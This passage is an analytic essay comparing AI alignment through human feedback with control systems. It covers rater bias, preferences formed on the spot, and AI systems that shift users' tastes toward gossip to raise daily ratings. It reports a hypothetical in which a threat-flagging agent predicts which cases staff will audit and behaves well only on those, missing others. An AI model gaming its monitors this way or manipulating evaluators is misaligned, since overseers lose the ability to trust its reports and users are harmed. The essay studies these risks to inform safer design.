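The claim that raters are biased about a joke has no clear meaning until someone chooses a standard to compare their ratings with. A developer can choose one, such as what people think after seeing the outcome, and define bias as the gap between raters' quick ratings and that standard. The arithmetic of bias then holds exactly, but its result depends on the standard chosen. The formula for averaging ratings needs no such standard, because it is a theorem about what the average rater would answer.

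### One person sets the dial and reads the thermometer

Dubberly Design Office's *Systems Theory in Design* (2020) notes that the goal of a simple control system comes from outside it. A householder sets the dial to 20°C, and the thermometer only measures the room. Human evaluators supply both the target and the measurement, since a developer usually learns what people want from the same evaluator choices that show how well the AI system is doing.

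In the thermostat equation, a thermometer that reads too high has the same effect as a dial set too low. An engineer can tell the two apart by looking at the dial. An evaluator's wants can't be inspected directly, and Armstrong and Mindermann found that behaviour alone can't separate them from mistakes.

Developers can set a target by writing down what they want and asking other people to rate responses against it. An auditor can then find raters who depart from the written instructions. This works well for an instruction such as "state the maximum dose" but less well for "be respectful", because raters have to decide for themselves what counts as respectful.

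The text may also be wrong, so somebody has to be able to revise it. Similarly, a householder who feels cold turns up the thermostat's dial, which adds an outer loop around the thermostat. In that loop, the householder's feeling is again both the target and the measurement. The theorem that feedback can't remove a sensor's offset still holds for errors measured against a fixed text, but we can't use it to determine whether a rater's disagreement with the text is a mistake or a reason to change the text.

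### Answers that people make up on the spot

A cold thermometer slightly cools a small cup of tea, but the tea had a temperature before it was measured. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many answers in preference datasets correspond to no real preference, because people form a view when asked and the wording influences it. The choice-blindness experiments, in which people defended responses they had rejected, also suggest this.

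Suppose 40% of raters have a settled view, and they split 70–30 in favour of answer A. The other 60% have no view, and 80% of them pick whichever answer the question seems to favour. If the wording favours A, A gets 76% of the vote. If it favours B, A gets 40%. With a thousand raters, each figure would be accurate to about 3 percentage points, so a developer could be confident in either result.

Under the theorem, averaging still estimates how people answer this particular question. Treating that average as an estimate of a hidden preference is a reasonable analogy for the 40% with settled views, but it fails for the other 60%, who have no preference to estimate.

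The best reply is that a developer can test for consistency by asking the same people both versions of the question and giving more weight to those whose answer stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues propose using consistency to measure how strong a preference is, although people can also be consistently wrong or consistently follow a habit.

Other researchers treat the influence of wording as useful. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing only the question shifted people's preferences and could improve the reward learned from them, though the effect varied with the task and the statistical model. The aim is for people to answer the way the learning algorithm already assumes they do, which makes their answers easier to learn from. But if nobody knows the right answer independently, a developer could mistake answers that fit the algorithm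 for answers that reflect what people want.

### A plant that can change its sensor

A chatbot, unlike a furnace, can change what its evaluators believe and even what they like. Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, point out that classical control assumes the mathematical model of a system stays the same whatever signals the controller sends. When an AI system gives people information and then learns from how they respond, it creates a feedback loop that may have been absent from the data used to build that model, so the model can stop being valid.

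*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to people whose reward functions can change, including through the AI's own actions. Suppose a user values a serious article at 2 points and gossip at 1. After a day of reading gossip, the user values gossip at 5 points and a serious article at 0.

| The system shows ten days of | Total by the user's first tastes | Total by each day's tastes | Total by the user's final tastes |
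|---|---|---|---|
| Serious articles | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gossip | 10 | 46 | 50 |

A system that maximises daily ratings will choose gossip. The user would reject that choice based on their original tastes but approve of it based on their final ones. Many people would welcome the same change in taste if it were towards chamber music instead, so the numbers alone don't show which influence is acceptable. The 2024 study compares eight definitions of alignment for such cases and concludes that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

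*Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that if we judge systems by how well they satisfy the preferences people express, a system that respects people's choices can look the same as one that succeeds by shaping what they want.

Barrett and colleagues describe a simpler way for an AI to mislead a sensor, without changing people's tastes. In their hypothetical case, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chat groups, and staff check samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. An agent that could predict which conversations they would check might behave well only on those and miss a fifth of all other threats. Every sample would then look perfect, however large. If the agent missed a fifth of all threats but couldn't predict the samples, staff who checked 20 real threats would find at least one miss 99% of the time.

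A system can exploit the measurements taken of it. Perrier replies that any method based on optimisation faces this problem, and that control theory at least has tools for handling adversaries, such as planning for the worst case. These tools give guarantees. If influence can shift any rating by at most half a point, then a response rated 1.2 points above another must really be at least 0.2 points better. But somebody has to supply the half-point limit, and training may produce forms of influence that nobody tested when setting it.

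The formulas for independent raters and the optimality of the Kalman filter both fail here because they assume that errors don't respond to the policy. Worst-case results such as Everitt and colleagues' still hold. If fewer than half of the viewpoints are corrupt, the majority is right even if the system chose which ones to corrupt.

### Sudden changes and missing state variables

A navigator can describe a spacecraft's state with a few numbers for position and velocity, and use physics to predict how they will change. There is no agreed set of numbers for describing how well an AI system's aims match its developer's. Small changes in training might also have large effects, or a system might behave differently once it passes some threshold of ability. Critics of the rocket comparison add that a developer who could reliably measure misalignment could simply train the model to reduce it, and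 that feedback control can't make up for the lack of such a measure.

The usual reply is that a controller needs surprisingly little knowledge of what it controls. A thermostat works without a model of the house. Suppose each round of correction changes an error x as follows:

new x = x − k × g × x

Here k is how strongly the developer reacts and g is how strongly the model responds. The error shrinks whenever k × g lies between 0 and 2. With k = 0.5, any g between 0 and 4 works, so the developer can be far off in estimating g but must get its sign right. If g is −1, so that corrections backfire, the error grows by half each round and is about 58 times as large after ten rounds.

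A thermostat's designer knows that opening the gas valve warms the house, but the effects of correcting an AI system are less certain. In the chat-monitoring case, Barrett and colleagues imagine that staff add a keyword for the agent to flag, and the agent responds by changing its whole approach and detecting fewer threats overall. Unlike a rocket's navigator, developers can pause between versions to test whether a correction worked, which removes much of the delay but doesn't improve the test.

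Control theorists have also begun to apply their methods to the inside of language models. Nosrati and colleagues survey work that treats models as state-space systems, in which equations describe how an internal state changes from step to step. Some architectures, such as Mamba, use such equations directly. Researchers can then ask whether the state is stable and whether they can infer it from the outputs. They can prove theorems about these properties, but the theorems concern the model's computations. A proof that outputs stay within bounds doesn't show that they are true, since a false answer can satisfy the same bounds.

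Stability limits and the data-rate theorem remain analogies for the loop that runs through human judgement until someone can measure an error and show how it grows and responds to correction. They still support sensible precautions, such as making smaller corrections when feedback is late. Perrier argues that control theory has methods for uncertain and complex systems, and that approximate models can provide useful bounds. This is true when the uncertainty has known limits, but a sudden change in behaviour could exceed them.

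The safety engineers' version of the comparison is weakened least, because it includes no guarantee of stability. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their method can cover systems far more capable than today's, for which no effective control structure may exist. They suggest the analysis could still be useful if it showed designers that they were about to build something nobody could control.
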